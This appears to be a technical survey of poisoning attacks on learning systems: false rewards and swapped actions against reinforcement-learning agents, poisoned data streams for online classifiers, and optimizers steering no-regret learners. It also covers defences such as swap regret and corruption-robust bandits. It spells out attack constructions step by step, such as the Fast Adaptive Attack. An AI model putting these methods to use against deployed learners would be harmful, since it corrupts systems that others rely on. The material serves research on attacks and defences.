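$$\Delta_1=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,m,\qquad\Delta_2=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\max_s g(s),\qquad\Delta_3=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\max_s g(s).$$

If $\Delta$ is below $\Delta_1$, the agent eventually learns the truly best policy despite the attack. If $\Delta$ is below $\Delta_2$, the agent may choose wrong actions in some states, but the attacker cannot keep it following the whole target policy. The attacker can do so if $\Delta$ is above $\Delta_3$.

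In the chain, the attacker cares only about the leftmost state, where moving right leads by 0.146. This is also the smallest lead in the chain, so $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are both 0.007, while $\Delta_3$ is 0.139. The theorems leave open the wide range between $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$. The ratio of $\Delta_3$ to $\Delta_2$ is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 for 0.99.

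Zhang and colleagues prove that an attack works above $\Delta_3$ by constructing one. The attacker first chooses the values he wants the agent to learn. In each state he cares about, he raises the values of acceptable actions by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lowers those of the others by the same amount. He then works out the rewards that would produce these values. With $\Delta=0.15$, hitting the wall would be worth 0.391 and moving right 0.379. He has to add 0.139 to the reward for hitting the wall and subtract 0.079 from the reward for moving right. He also has to add 0.060 to the reward for moving left from the second state, because the leftmost state is now worth less and he doesn't want this to lower other values.

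This attack would not count as successful under the definition used for bandits. The agent ends up at the wall, and the attacker alters the feedback by 0.139 at every step the agent spends there, so the total alteration grows in proportion to the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues instead count the rounds in which the agent's estimates disagree with the target policy.

They suggest that designers could protect an agent by choosing rewards that leave a large gap between the best action and the others. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply the thresholds by ten, which helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same.

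### Leading the agent to the right states

The constructed attack uses the same alteration every time the agent makes a given move. Zhang and colleagues call it non-adaptive because it does not depend on what the agent currently believes. It may take an extremely long time to work, because the agent must first visit every state and try every action many times.

A bandit learner can try any arm with a single exploratory choice, but in the chain, an agent that currently prefers to move left needs a series of exploratory choices to get far to the right. If it explores with probability 0.1, it moves right in 5 percent of steps. The chance of four moves right in a row is 1 in 160,000, and the chance of the nine needed to cross a chain of ten states is about 1 in 500 billion. Zhang and colleagues show that the time an epsilon-greedy agent takes to cover the chain can grow exponentially with the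 number of states. Their upper bound for the non-adaptive attack also grows exponentially, but an upper bound doesn't prove that every such attack must be slow.

An adaptive attacker uses the agent's current estimates to lead it where he needs it. The Fast Adaptive Attack works as follows:

1. The attacker lists the states in which he wants to control the agent's choice, starting with the one farthest from where the agent begins.
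2. He takes the first state on the list where the agent doesn't yet prefer the target action, and works out the quickest route there.
3. Whenever the agent takes a step along this route, he raises the reward just enough to make that step the agent's preferred choice. Whenever it takes another step, he lowers the reward just enough to put it off.
4. Once the agent arrives, he teaches it the target action in the same way and moves on to the next state. He never undoes what he has already taught.

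The order matters because a target action can make other states harder to reach. If the attacker first taught the agent to walk into the wall, he would then have trouble getting it to states farther along the chain.

Let $k$ be the number of states in which the attacker wants to control the choice, $n$ the number of all states, $b$ the number of actions, $H$ the longest possible episode and $\varepsilon$ the exploration probability. The expected number of rounds in which the agent disagrees with the target policy is then at most

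$$\frac{b}{1-\varepsilon}\left[nkH+D\left(\frac{b}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}\right],$$

where $D$ is the longest time the agent needs on average to get from one state to another by the best route. For 20 states, two actions, episodes of up to 40 moves, an exploration probability of 0.1 and a $D$ of 21, the bound is about 2,700 rounds if the attacker cares about one state.

The power $k$ comes from states that the attacker has already dealt with. If one of them lies on the way to the next, the agent can get past it only by exploring, which takes up to $b/\varepsilon$ attempts on average. In the example, $(b/\varepsilon)^k$ is 20 for one state, 8,000 for three and about 10 trillion for ten, so the attack is fast only if the attacker wants to control very few states. More exploration helps the attacker here, because the agent gets past the states already dealt with sooner.

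The attacker also needs larger alterations. With a learning rate of 0.1, he has to change a reward by 2 to move an estimate by 0.2 in one update. The theorem assumes that the limit $\Delta$ is always large enough for the alterations he needs.

In experiments Zhang reports in his thesis, the time the Fast Adaptive Attack needed grew only linearly with the length of the chain. He and his colleagues also trained an attacker by deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the table, and attacked a deep agent that had to balance a pole on a cart. In another experiment in the thesis, false rewards taught a simulated robot called Half-Cheetah to run backwards. These results from 2020 and 2021 show that attacks on deep agents were possible early on, but they provide little evidence about current systems.

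### Swapped actions and limits on rewards

Liu and Lai extended their action-swapping attack from bandits to reinforcement learning in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021). When the attacker replaces the agent's action, the agent attributes the resulting reward and next state to the action it had chosen. One version of the attack works on any efficient agent but requires knowledge of the environment. Another version, LCB-H, doesn't need this knowledge and performs nearly as well.

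The proofs cover agents with a table of states and actions, and they restrict which policies the attacker can choose as his target. In the chain, for example, he could carry out a left move whenever the agent tried to move right from the leftmost state. Both moves would then seem equally bad, and he has no worse action to substitute. Liu and Lai acknowledge that if the target violates this restriction, the attack may fail or need a number of swaps proportional to the length of the run. A later paper, *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024), studies action attacks in continuous problems.

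Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that the attacker's power depends on whether rewards have limits. An example with two steps per episode shows why. A delivery robot starts at a fork, and the attacker wants it to go left. The left road gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to a depot with probability 0.7 and to an empty yard otherwise. The right road gives a reward of 0.5 and always leads to the depot. In the second step, the robot receives a reward of 1 at the depot and 0 in the yard. Going left is therefore worth $0.2+0.7=0.9$ and going right $0.5+1=1.5$.

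Suppose false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can report 0 for the right road, but going right is still worth 1 because it leads to the depot. He can't make the depot look bad without altering the reward there in most episodes, since a robot that follows the target policy reaches it 70 percent of the time. In a bandit problem with the same limits, lowering every rival action's reward to 0 is enough whenever the target has a positive average reward. That isn't enough here, because the rival action leads to a reward that the attacker has to leave unchanged.

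The table shows what other powers would do for him.

| What the attacker can do | Going left seems worth | Going right seems worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Report rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Swap actions | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Swap actions and report rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Report any reward, here −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An attacker with both powers sends the robot left whenever it tries to go right, and reports a reward of 0 for that step. The robot then reaches the depot no more often than if it had chosen left, and it also seems to earn less on the way.

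Rangi and colleagues proved that an attacker who manipulates both rewards and actions can lead any learner with the best possible rate of regret to any target policy, without knowing the environment. The total manipulation is of order $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the length of the run, and no attacker can improve on this order. If rewards are unbounded, manipulating rewards alone is enough, again with a total of order $\sqrt T$.

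### Deciding in advance whether an attack can work

These results show that some problems resist false rewards, but not which ones. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) give a condition for telling which do among linear Markov decision processes. In this model, each state-action pair has a list of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$. The transition probabilities are linear in these features, and so is the expected reward, which at step $h$ of an episode is $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h$ for unknown weights $\theta_h$. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

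The attacker sees each state, action and reward before he decides what to report. A problem is attackable for a given target policy if a successful attack exists against every low-regret learner. Success means the same as in a bandit problem, except that $T$ now counts episodes. To test this, one looks for false weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest lead $\epsilon$:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\theta^\dagger,\,\epsilon}\;\epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad&Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge Q^\dagger_h(s,a)+\epsilon\;\text{ for every other action } a,\\&\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\&\lVert\theta_h^\dagger\rVert\le\sqrt d.\end{aligned}$$

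$Q^\dagger_h$ is the value of an action at step $h$ under the false weights. The first two lines apply only to states that the target policy visits. The target's own rewards must stay the same, as in the test for linear bandits, which is the case of one-step episodes. By the theorem, the problem is attackable exactly when the largest lead, $\epsilon^*$, is positive.

Suppose the false rewards at the fork are limited to between 0 and 1, in place of the third line. The left road is worth 0.9, and the attacker can lower the right road's value only to 1.0, so $\epsilon^*=-0.1$ and the attack fails. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report the same value for a two-step counterexample constructed by Rangi and colleagues.

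If the reward for the left road is 0.4 instead of 0.2, going left is worth 1.1 and $\epsilon^*$ becomes $+0.1$. The attacker reports 0 whenever the robot takes the right road and otherwise does nothing. Each right turn adds at least 0.1 to the regret in the altered record. If this regret is at most 5,000 over a million episodes, the robot turns right at most 50,000 times, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most 25,000 in total.

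The kind of limit can determine whether the fork is attackable. The fork has four state-action pairs, so the third line of the original program would allow the attacker to report almost −2 for the right road, making both versions of the fork attackable.

### What the proof covers

The proof that an attack works when $\epsilon^*$ is positive is modeled on the oracle attack. The attacker reports rewards from the false weights whenever the agent leaves the target policy, and the agent's regret guarantee limits how often this happens.

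One step of this argument is incomplete. The program assumes that an agent goes back to following the target policy after a wrong action. But the action may lead to states that the target policy never visits, and the program doesn't ensure that the target policy is best there. The agent might find something better in those states and keep returning. If each state and action has its own feature, the attacker can prevent this by lowering all the rewards in those states. He may not be able to when states share features, so a positive $\epsilon^*$ might not be enough.

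For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that when $\epsilon^*$ is negative, one low-regret learner, LSVI-UCB, resists every attack that changes the feedback only a little overall. LSVI-UCB works backwards from the last step of an episode, fits linear weights to the rewards and later values, and adds a bonus for uncertainty much as LinUCB does. The argument extends the one for LinUCB to several steps. Under a successful attack, the agent visits each state on the target's path in a fixed share of the episodes, so its estimates there approach the true values, first for the last step and then for each earlier one. The estimates must also rank the target actions above the others in late episodes. They then correspond to false weights that satisfy the program with $\epsilon\ge0$, which contradicts a negative $\epsilon^*$.

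The case $\epsilon^*=0$ needs a separate argument, with the same result.

A problem that resists attack in this sense can still be unsafe for other learners. Suppose a robot treats the two roads as arms of a bandit and records only its total reward per episode. After each right turn, the attacker reports 0 at the fork and 0 at the depot. The right road then averages 0, and the robot settles on the left one even though $\epsilon^*$ is −0.1. LSVI-UCB would avoid this because it keeps a single value for the depot, based mostly on the many visits after left turns, when the attacker leaves the rewards unaltered.

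The paper describes LSVI-UCB as a standard algorithm, but the proof uses a modified version. The setting that pulls the algorithm's estimates towards zero is fixed in the original, but grows with the square root of the number of episodes in the modified version. The modified version's regret bound grows like $T^{3/4}$, so part of the proven resistance applies to an algorithm that learns more slowly than the original.

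Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also say their condition reproduces Zhang and colleagues' threshold $\Delta_3$, but the two results describe different attacks. The lead they give, $2(\Delta-\Delta_3)/(1+\gamma)$, matches the one in Zhang's construction. However, that construction changes the target action's reward on every visit, which violates the second line of the program.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to estimate it. The paper's attack for this case has the same two stages as the one on linear bandits. If the first stage lasts about $\sqrt T$ episodes, the total change to the rewards is again of order $T^{3/4}$. This theorem applies to a particular family of learners and assumes that both stages succeed. Even if the attacker's calculation yields no suitable penalties for the other actions, another attack might still work.

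### The test on deep reinforcement learning

Few realistic environments are linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which rewards and transitions are approximately linear. They applied their condition to these features, ran the attack for 20,000 episodes, and checked whether the agent had learned the target behaviour. For each task they used 100 cases with a positive $\epsilon^*$ and 100 without. The table gives the share of cases in which the condition predicted the outcome correctly.

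| Task | Target behaviour | Predicted attackable | Predicted robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (a grid world) | Never reach the gift | 98% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | Head for the wrong hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

To check whether the attacker's total alteration grew more slowly over time, they also fitted a straight line to its early growth and compared later totals with it. The later totals fell below the line in all the cases predicted to be attackable and in at most 8 percent of those predicted to be robust.

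The experiments support the condition for the learned features, but they don't show whether Half-Cheetah itself is safe. CTRL learns different features on each run, and the researchers stopped it early and adjusted its settings until they had enough attackable and robust cases. The cases for a task are therefore different approximations of the same environment. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee may not carry over to the original environment, although its conclusion claims accurate predictions there.

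The evidence is also weaker for the robust cases than for the attackable ones. The researchers tested these predictions with their own attack, derived from the same program, so a failure shows only that this attack didn't work. In FrozenLake, an agent that had failed to learn the task would also count as showing the target behaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers measured how errors in the inputs affect the verdict, using artificial linear problems with 20 states, five actions and ten steps per episode. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the reward weights, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98 percent of the clear cases, but in only 60 percent of cases where $\epsilon^*$ was within 0.1 of zero. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, but even a little noise in the features often did. This matters for deep agents because their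 features are estimates.

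## Since 2018: poisoned data streams and players who steer learners

In a bandit problem under attack, the learner explores and an attacker falsifies its feedback. Other kinds of online learning have only one of these features. An attacker can falsify the labelled emails that a spam filter learns from, but the filter does not explore, because it receives emails whatever it predicts. In a repeated game, the learner explores and the rewards it records are real, but an opponent can still lead it astray with ordinary moves.

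### Learners that do not choose their data

An online classifier predicts the label of each example as it arrives, then sees a label and adjusts its weights. The usual method is online gradient descent. After the example $(x_t,y_t)$ it sets

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\nabla\ell(w_t;x_t,y_t),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of the prediction and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) considers an attacker who knows the learner's method and the whole stream in advance. He may change a limited number of examples in any way that keeps them within the valid range. He aims to make the classifier wrong as often as possible, either at the end of the stream or throughout it.

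The value of altering an example depends on its position. Consider a learner that keeps a single number $w$ and moves it a fraction $\eta_t$ of the way towards each new label. Adding 1 to label $s$ moves the final value by

$$\eta_s\prod_{r=s+1}^{T}(1-\eta_r).$$

With a constant rate of 0.1, changing the last label moves the final value by 0.1, while the same change 50 labels earlier moves it by 0.0005. If the rate is $1/(2t)$ and there are 400 labels, the first label counts about 23 times as much as the last.

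Wang and Chaudhuri's three attacks differ in which positions in the stream they alter. The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example has the most influence at that moment. The interval attack tries out blocks of consecutive examples and alters the best one. The teach-and-reinforce attack makes some of its alterations at the beginning and spreads the rest evenly over the stream.

Wang and Chaudhuri tested these attacks on streams of 400 examples from synthetic data, handwritten digits, pictures of footwear and spam emails. The classifier was partly trained beforehand and was more than 90 percent accurate on unaltered streams. The attacks did more damage than attacks that flipped labels or ignored the order of the data, although they were less effective on the synthetic examples. When only the final classifier mattered, the incremental and interval attacks concentrated on the end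 of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and on the start if it fell fast. Learners with fast-falling rates were also the most vulnerable, probably because they depend heavily on a few early examples. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging the classifier's recent weights as a defence, but did not test it.

### Planning without knowing the future

A real attacker cannot read tomorrow's emails. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore treated the attack as a problem of optimal control, the branch of mathematics concerned with steering a system over time. The attacker sees the learner's current model $w_t$ and the true example $z_t$, and replaces the example with $z_t'$. He tries to minimise the expected value of

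$$\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl[\lambda\,g(w_t)+c(z_t,z_t')\bigr],$$

where $g$ measures how far the model is from the one he wants, $c$ is the cost of the alteration, $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, as in reinforcement learning.

He does not know which examples will come, so he plans with the ones he has seen:

1. He draws a plausible future stream from past examples.
2. He computes the best alterations for the next several steps of that stream.
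3. He carries out only the first alteration, then plans again when the next example arrives.

In one test, the data clustered around −1 and +1, and the learner tried to locate the two centres. It started with guesses of −2 and +2, which the attacker wanted to push to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's combined penalty for missing the target and altering the data was 3,643 if he did nothing. A greedy attacker, who considered only the current step's penalty, reduced the total to 3,372. An attacker who planned ahead reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by one who knew the whole data stream.

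The planner made large alterations at first to move the guesses toward the target, then smaller ones to keep them near it. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on ten real data sets, where the greedy attack was barely better than no attack. They also trained an attacker with deep reinforcement learning, and it did nearly as well as the planner on most of the data sets.

### How far a constant push moves the learner

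A model simple enough to solve shows most clearly how large those later alterations have to be. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, call the source of true labels the teacher and the learner the student. The attacker moves each label a fraction $a$ of the way from the teacher's label towards the one he wants.

Suppose that both labels are linear functions of the inputs and that the student learns from very large batches. It then fits the labels it receives and settles a fraction $a$ of the way from the teacher's weights to the attacker's target. Apart from a common factor, the attacker's cost per step is

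$$(1-a)^2+Ca^2,$$

where the first term is for missing his target, the second is for altering labels, and $C$ sets the price of alterations. The total is smallest when $1-a=Ca$, or

$$a=\frac{1}{C+1}.$$

At $C=1$ the attacker moves every label halfway toward his target, and the student ends up halfway between the teacher and that target. The attacker keeps altering labels by this much for as long as the student learns.

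A small change in the attacker's effort can still have a large effect. Suppose he wants the student to give the opposite of every correct answer, so his target weights are minus the teacher's. The student's weights are then $(1-2a)$ times the teacher's. If alterations are penalised slightly more than at $C=1$, $a is just under one half and the student classifies everything correctly, though with very small weights. If they are penalised slightly less, the sign flips and the student gets everything wrong.

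The attacker does better with small batches because he can fit each alteration to the few examples in the batch. At $C=1$, an attacker who plans one step ahead moves the average student 75 percent of the way to his target if examples arrive singly, and 55 percent if they arrive in batches of ten. Clean data reduces his influence. With very large batches at $C=1$, he moves the average student half of the way to the target if he can alter the whole batch, and a third of the way if he can alter only half of it.

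The one-step attacker in this model is also called greedy, but unlike the greedy attacker of 2019, he performs nearly as well as one who knows the future. The difference seems to come from how much weight he gives the next step. Margiotta and colleagues multiply the importance of the next step's result by a factor that stands in for all the later steps. This factor is about 50 in their simulations of the linear student.

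They also attacked undefended classifiers of handwritten digits and of cat and dog pictures, including large image networks in which only the last layer kept learning. Accuracy again collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength, as the simple model predicts.

### Why the attacker has to keep paying

In the simulations of the linear student, each new batch removes about 2 percent of the gap between the student and the teacher. If the attacker stopped, half of his effect would be gone after 35 batches.

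A falling learning rate delays the recovery. With a rate of $1/t$, the single-number learner keeps the average of all labels so far, and early false labels lose influence only as true ones accumulate. To keep that average $\delta$ away from the truth after $T$ labels, the attacker still has to alter the labels by a total of $\delta T$. Early damage lasts only if the rate falls so fast that the learner practically stops learning.

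An attacker who cares only about the learner's value at a single moment can alter much less of the data. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the last 50 labels determine 99.5 percent of that value. He can leave the stream alone until shortly before that moment, so the amount he must alter doesn't depend on how long the stream has been running.

In the example of two articles with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the attacker needs few changes largely because the learner sees only the response to the article it shows. Suppose the site could learn how each visitor would have responded to both articles, and always showed the one with the better average. To keep the worse one ahead, an attacker would have to alter the records by 0.2 per visitor, or 200,000 clicks for a million visitors. Against UCB1, the earlier bound was about 420 deleted clicks. The learner that sees both responses is harder to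 mislead because it keeps collecting evidence about the better article even while it shows the other one.

An attacker has to alter the feedback each time a bandit learner explores a better arm, so exploration itself is not what makes the learner controllable with little tampering. Against a classifier that sees every label, the attacker has to act at every step.

### A seller who lures a buyer

In a repeated game, a learner's rewards depend on another player's moves, and that player can choose those moves based on the learner's method. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, studied this in an auction with one seller and one buyer. They were motivated by search engines that sell advertising space, and they cite research finding that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with low-regret learning.

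Many common learners, including versions of Exp3, are *mean-based*. They rarely choose an action that would have earned much less than another if each had been played in every round so far. More precisely, if the gap exceeds $\gamma T$, the learner picks the worse action with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

Suppose the seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The buyer values it at 1/4 in half of the rounds, at 1/2 in a quarter and at 1 in a quarter, in random order. With a fixed price, the seller earns at most 1/4 per round on average, or 300 in total. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away whenever the buyer bids 1 in the first 600 rounds, then charges 1 for it in the last 600. The buyer can always bid 0 and get nothing.

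For each value, the buyer learns separately whether bidding 1 pays. The table shows how the total for that bid develops.

| Buyer's value | Total after the 600 free rounds | Change per round at a price of 1 | Stops buying after round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | −3/4 | 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | −1/2 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | does not stop |

Between rounds 601 and 800 the buyer therefore pays 1 every time, even when the item is worth only 1/4 to it. After round 800 it still buys in about half the rounds. The seller earns 200 in each of these two stretches, or 400 altogether. Giving the item away at first cost him the 150 he could have earned at a fixed price.

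The buyer's regret still stays low. At a value of 1/2, its gains and losses cancel out, so it does no worse than if it had always bid 0. With a larger choice of bids and carefully timed prices, the seller can earn almost the item's full average value to the buyer, or close to 600 here. The same auction works for any distribution of values.

Much of this depends on the buyer being willing to bid above its own value. If it never does, the seller can still earn more than a fixed price would by lowering the minimum bid over time, but the gain is smaller. Braverman and colleagues give a scheme that would earn the seller 350 from the same buyer in 1,200 rounds.

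A better learner can remove the seller's advantage. When its value is 1/2, the buyer would have done better to copy what it does when its value is 1/4, and so stop buying after round 800. Braverman and colleagues construct a learner that has low regret relative to both this kind of copying and every fixed bid. Against this learner, the seller earns at most what the best fixed price would bring per round, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

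### Leading an opponent through a game

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the question from auctions to games in general. They call the player who exploits the learner the optimizer. They measure his earnings against the Stackelberg value, which is what he would earn per round if he could announce a mixture of moves in advance and the other player chose the best reply.

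Under mild conditions on the game, the optimizer can get nearly this much or more from any low-regret learner. He plays the mixture he would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the reply he wants is better than every other by a clear margin. The learner's regret guarantee then limits how often it replies differently. The oracle attack relies on the same limit, but here the optimizer does not falsify anything.

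The optimizer can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based learner. In a game from the paper, the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second. The learner's payoff for Top and Left is 0.1 here, but in the paper it is a very small number that depends on $\gamma$.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
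| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if he announces a mixture that plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 a round. If the mixture plays Bottom half the time or less and the learner replies with Right, the optimizer loses at least as much from Top, on average, as he gains from Bottom. The most he can get from an announced mixture is therefore 0.

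Suppose they play 1,000 rounds. The learner starts with Left, then always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next choice | Optimizer's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
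| 501 | 49 | −499 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 549 | 1 | −451 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right, if it breaks the tie that way | 0 |
| 551 | −1 | −449 | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 999 | −449 | −1 | 0 | Right | 898 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – | 900 |

In the first half, the optimizer plays Top, which gives Left a small lead and puts Mid 500 points behind. The optimizer then switches to Bottom, which erases Left's lead in 50 rounds, but Mid needs all 500 rounds to catch up. For the 450 rounds in between, the learner plays Right, even though Mid is the best reply to Bottom.

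The learner gains 50 from Left at first, loses 50 while Left's lead disappears, and gets 0 from Right, so it ends with 0. The best fixed action would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret. The optimizer still earns 900, whereas he would have earned 0 by announcing his play in advance.

A learner that always follows the highest total is a simplification, and it does not have low regret in every game. But Deng and colleagues prove the result for every mean-based learner, whether it sees the rewards of all actions or only of the one it chose. With the small payoff in the paper's version, the optimizer earns nearly 1 per round in the long run.

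### What swap regret prevents

Ordinary regret compares the learner with a single action played in every round. Swap regret also considers what would have happened if the learner had replaced each action, whenever it played it, with another of its choice:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r_t(\pi(i_t))-r_t(i_t)\bigr).$$

Here $i_t$ is the learner's action in round $t$, $r_t(i)$ is the reward action $i$ would have earned, and $\pi$ assigns each action a replacement, which can be the action itself.

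In the example, the learner played Right only while the optimizer was playing Bottom. If it had played Mid in those 450 rounds, it would have earned 450 more, so its swap regret is 450 although its ordinary regret is 0. Over the whole run, Mid looks no better than Right because it would have lost 500 in the first half. Swap regret excludes those losses because the learner was not playing Right then.

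Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the optimizer's average earnings cannot stay above the Stackelberg value. Any action the learner played in a substantial share of the run must be nearly the best reply to the optimizer's mix of moves in the rounds when the learner played it, since replacing it would otherwise have gained the learner a lot. The optimizer therefore earned at most about the Stackelberg value, on average, in those rounds.

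When the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret. The learner can replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both at once. The gain from making both replacements is the sum of the gains from making each alone, and each single replacement amounts to a comparison with a fixed action. An optimizer can therefore beat the Stackelberg value only against a learner with at least three actions. It also cannot beat that value in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

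Blum and Mansour had shown in 2005 how to turn any low-regret learner into one with low swap regret, so the protection is available. It does not extend to false feedback, because a learner with low swap regret also has low ordinary regret, and an attacker who rewrites its rewards can use that guarantee just as he uses Exp3's.

### Work of 2025 and 2026 on steering

For mean-based learners, Deng and colleagues described the optimizer's task as a control problem. The learner's state is its total payoff for each action, and each move by the optimizer changes those totals, pushing the learner towards choosing a different action. They left open how to compute the optimizer's best sequence of moves.

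In large games, even a nearly optimal plan can be too hard to compute. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan that falls short of the best one by less than a certain constant per round. P = NP would mean that a large class of hard search problems could be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman had proved this in 2025 for multiplicative weights, a relative of Exp3 that sees the rewards of all actions. The new result covers a broad class of deterministic mean-based learners and allows the optimizer to mix his moves in every round.

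The proof encodes a known hard problem as a game. The problem is to find a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. The optimizer in the game first spends rounds activating points and later collects rewards from them. If he activates two linked points, extra actions available to the learner limit his reward. Anyone who could find a plan close enough to the best could therefore tell whether the network contains a large unlinked set.

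This gives an ordinary learner little protection. The number of moves in these games grows with the horizon, but the optimizer in the three-action example only needs to switch once, from Top to Bottom. He can also profit from a plan that is far from the best one.

Zero-sum games are much easier. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an optimizer who knows the learner's current probabilities can simply play his best reply in each round. This earns him at least the value of the game per round, which is the amount he could secure against any opponent. Over all rounds, no plan can beat that value by a total of more than the learner's regret bound, so playing best replies comes within that bound of the best plan.

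These results assume that the optimizer knows how the learner will respond. If he does not, he has to experiment. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a learner that sets a regret budget, a limit on the regret it will accept, and uses it to act against the optimizer's exploration. A learner willing to accept more regret can depart further from its usual replies while the optimizer is studying it.

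### Arms that alter their own rewards

Sometimes each arm is controlled by someone who wants it to be chosen. A seller on a shopping site, for example, can buy false clicks for his own product but may be unable to alter his rivals' records. Feng, Parkes and Xu studied this case in 2020. In their model, each party tries to get its own arm chosen as often as possible, and can alter that arm's reward when the learner chooses it, within a total budget for the whole run.

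Such an arm cannot benefit from the lasting effect of a false bad record. Suppose its true click rate is 0.4, the best rival's is 0.6, and the seller can afford 1,000 false clicks. After $n$ showings, these clicks can raise its average by at most $1{,}000/n$. Once the site has shown it 5,000 times, its average is no higher than the rival's, and further showings lower it. By then the seller has gained about 5,000 showings, and the site has lost about 1,000 real clicks. To stay ahead for a million visitors, the seller would need about 200,000 false clicks.

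Feng, Parkes and Xu proved that the regret of UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling is at most of order $\max(B,K\ln T)$ under such manipulation, where $B$ is the sum of all the arms' budgets. The learner's loss therefore stays roughly proportional to the total amount of manipulation by the arms. By contrast, an outsider who lowers the rivals' rewards can cause a loss that grows with $T$ while the total change to the rewards grows only with $\ln T$.

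The table compares these settings with the bandit attacks.

| Setting | What the learner sees | What the attacker changes | Can his cost per round fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with false rewards | The reward of the arm it chose | The rivals' rewards | Yes, if the learner explores less and less |
| Stream of labelled examples | Every example | Labels or inputs | Not if he wants to hold the model away from the truth while it keeps learning |
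| Repeated game | The payoff of its own action, or of every action | Only his own moves | He has no tampering cost, but may give up income early on |
| Arms that alter their own rewards | The reward of the arm it chose | Only that arm's own reward | Not for a worse arm that wants the learner to keep choosing it |

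## Since 2018: learners built to withstand altered feedback

In 2018, Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker can control a bandit learner with little total alteration of its feedback. The same year, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme designed a learner whose regret grows only in proportion to the total alteration, in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. Both results are correct because their settings differ in whether the attacker acts before or after the learner draws its arm, and in which alterations count towards the total.

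### Who moves first

In the setting of Lykouris and colleagues, a round runs as follows:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. The world generates a reward for every arm.
3. The attacker sees these rewards and knows the probabilities. He decides how to alter the reward of each arm.
4. The learner draws an arm and receives its altered reward.

The cost of a round is the largest alteration the attacker prepared, even if the learner draws a different arm. Over the whole run this adds up to

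$$C=\sum_t\max_i|\alpha_t(i)|,$$

where $\alpha_t(i)$ is the alteration for arm $i$ in round $t$.

Suppose a learner has a million visitors and shows the better of two articles to one in a hundred of them, chosen at random. The article has a click rate of 0.6. An attacker who acts after the choice deletes the clicks from those 10,000 showings, which is about 6,000 deletions. An attacker who acts before the choice has to prepare a deletion for every visitor who would have clicked on the article, which is about 600,000.

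Whether the attacker acts before or after the learner chooses an arm matters only if the learner randomises. UCB does not, so an attacker can predict its next arm and is at no disadvantage when acting first, as Xu and colleagues' attack showed.

How alterations are counted also matters. If every prepared alteration counts toward $C$, true regret exceeds regret on the altered record by at most $2C$, and this bound protects Exp3 against Xu and colleagues' attacker.

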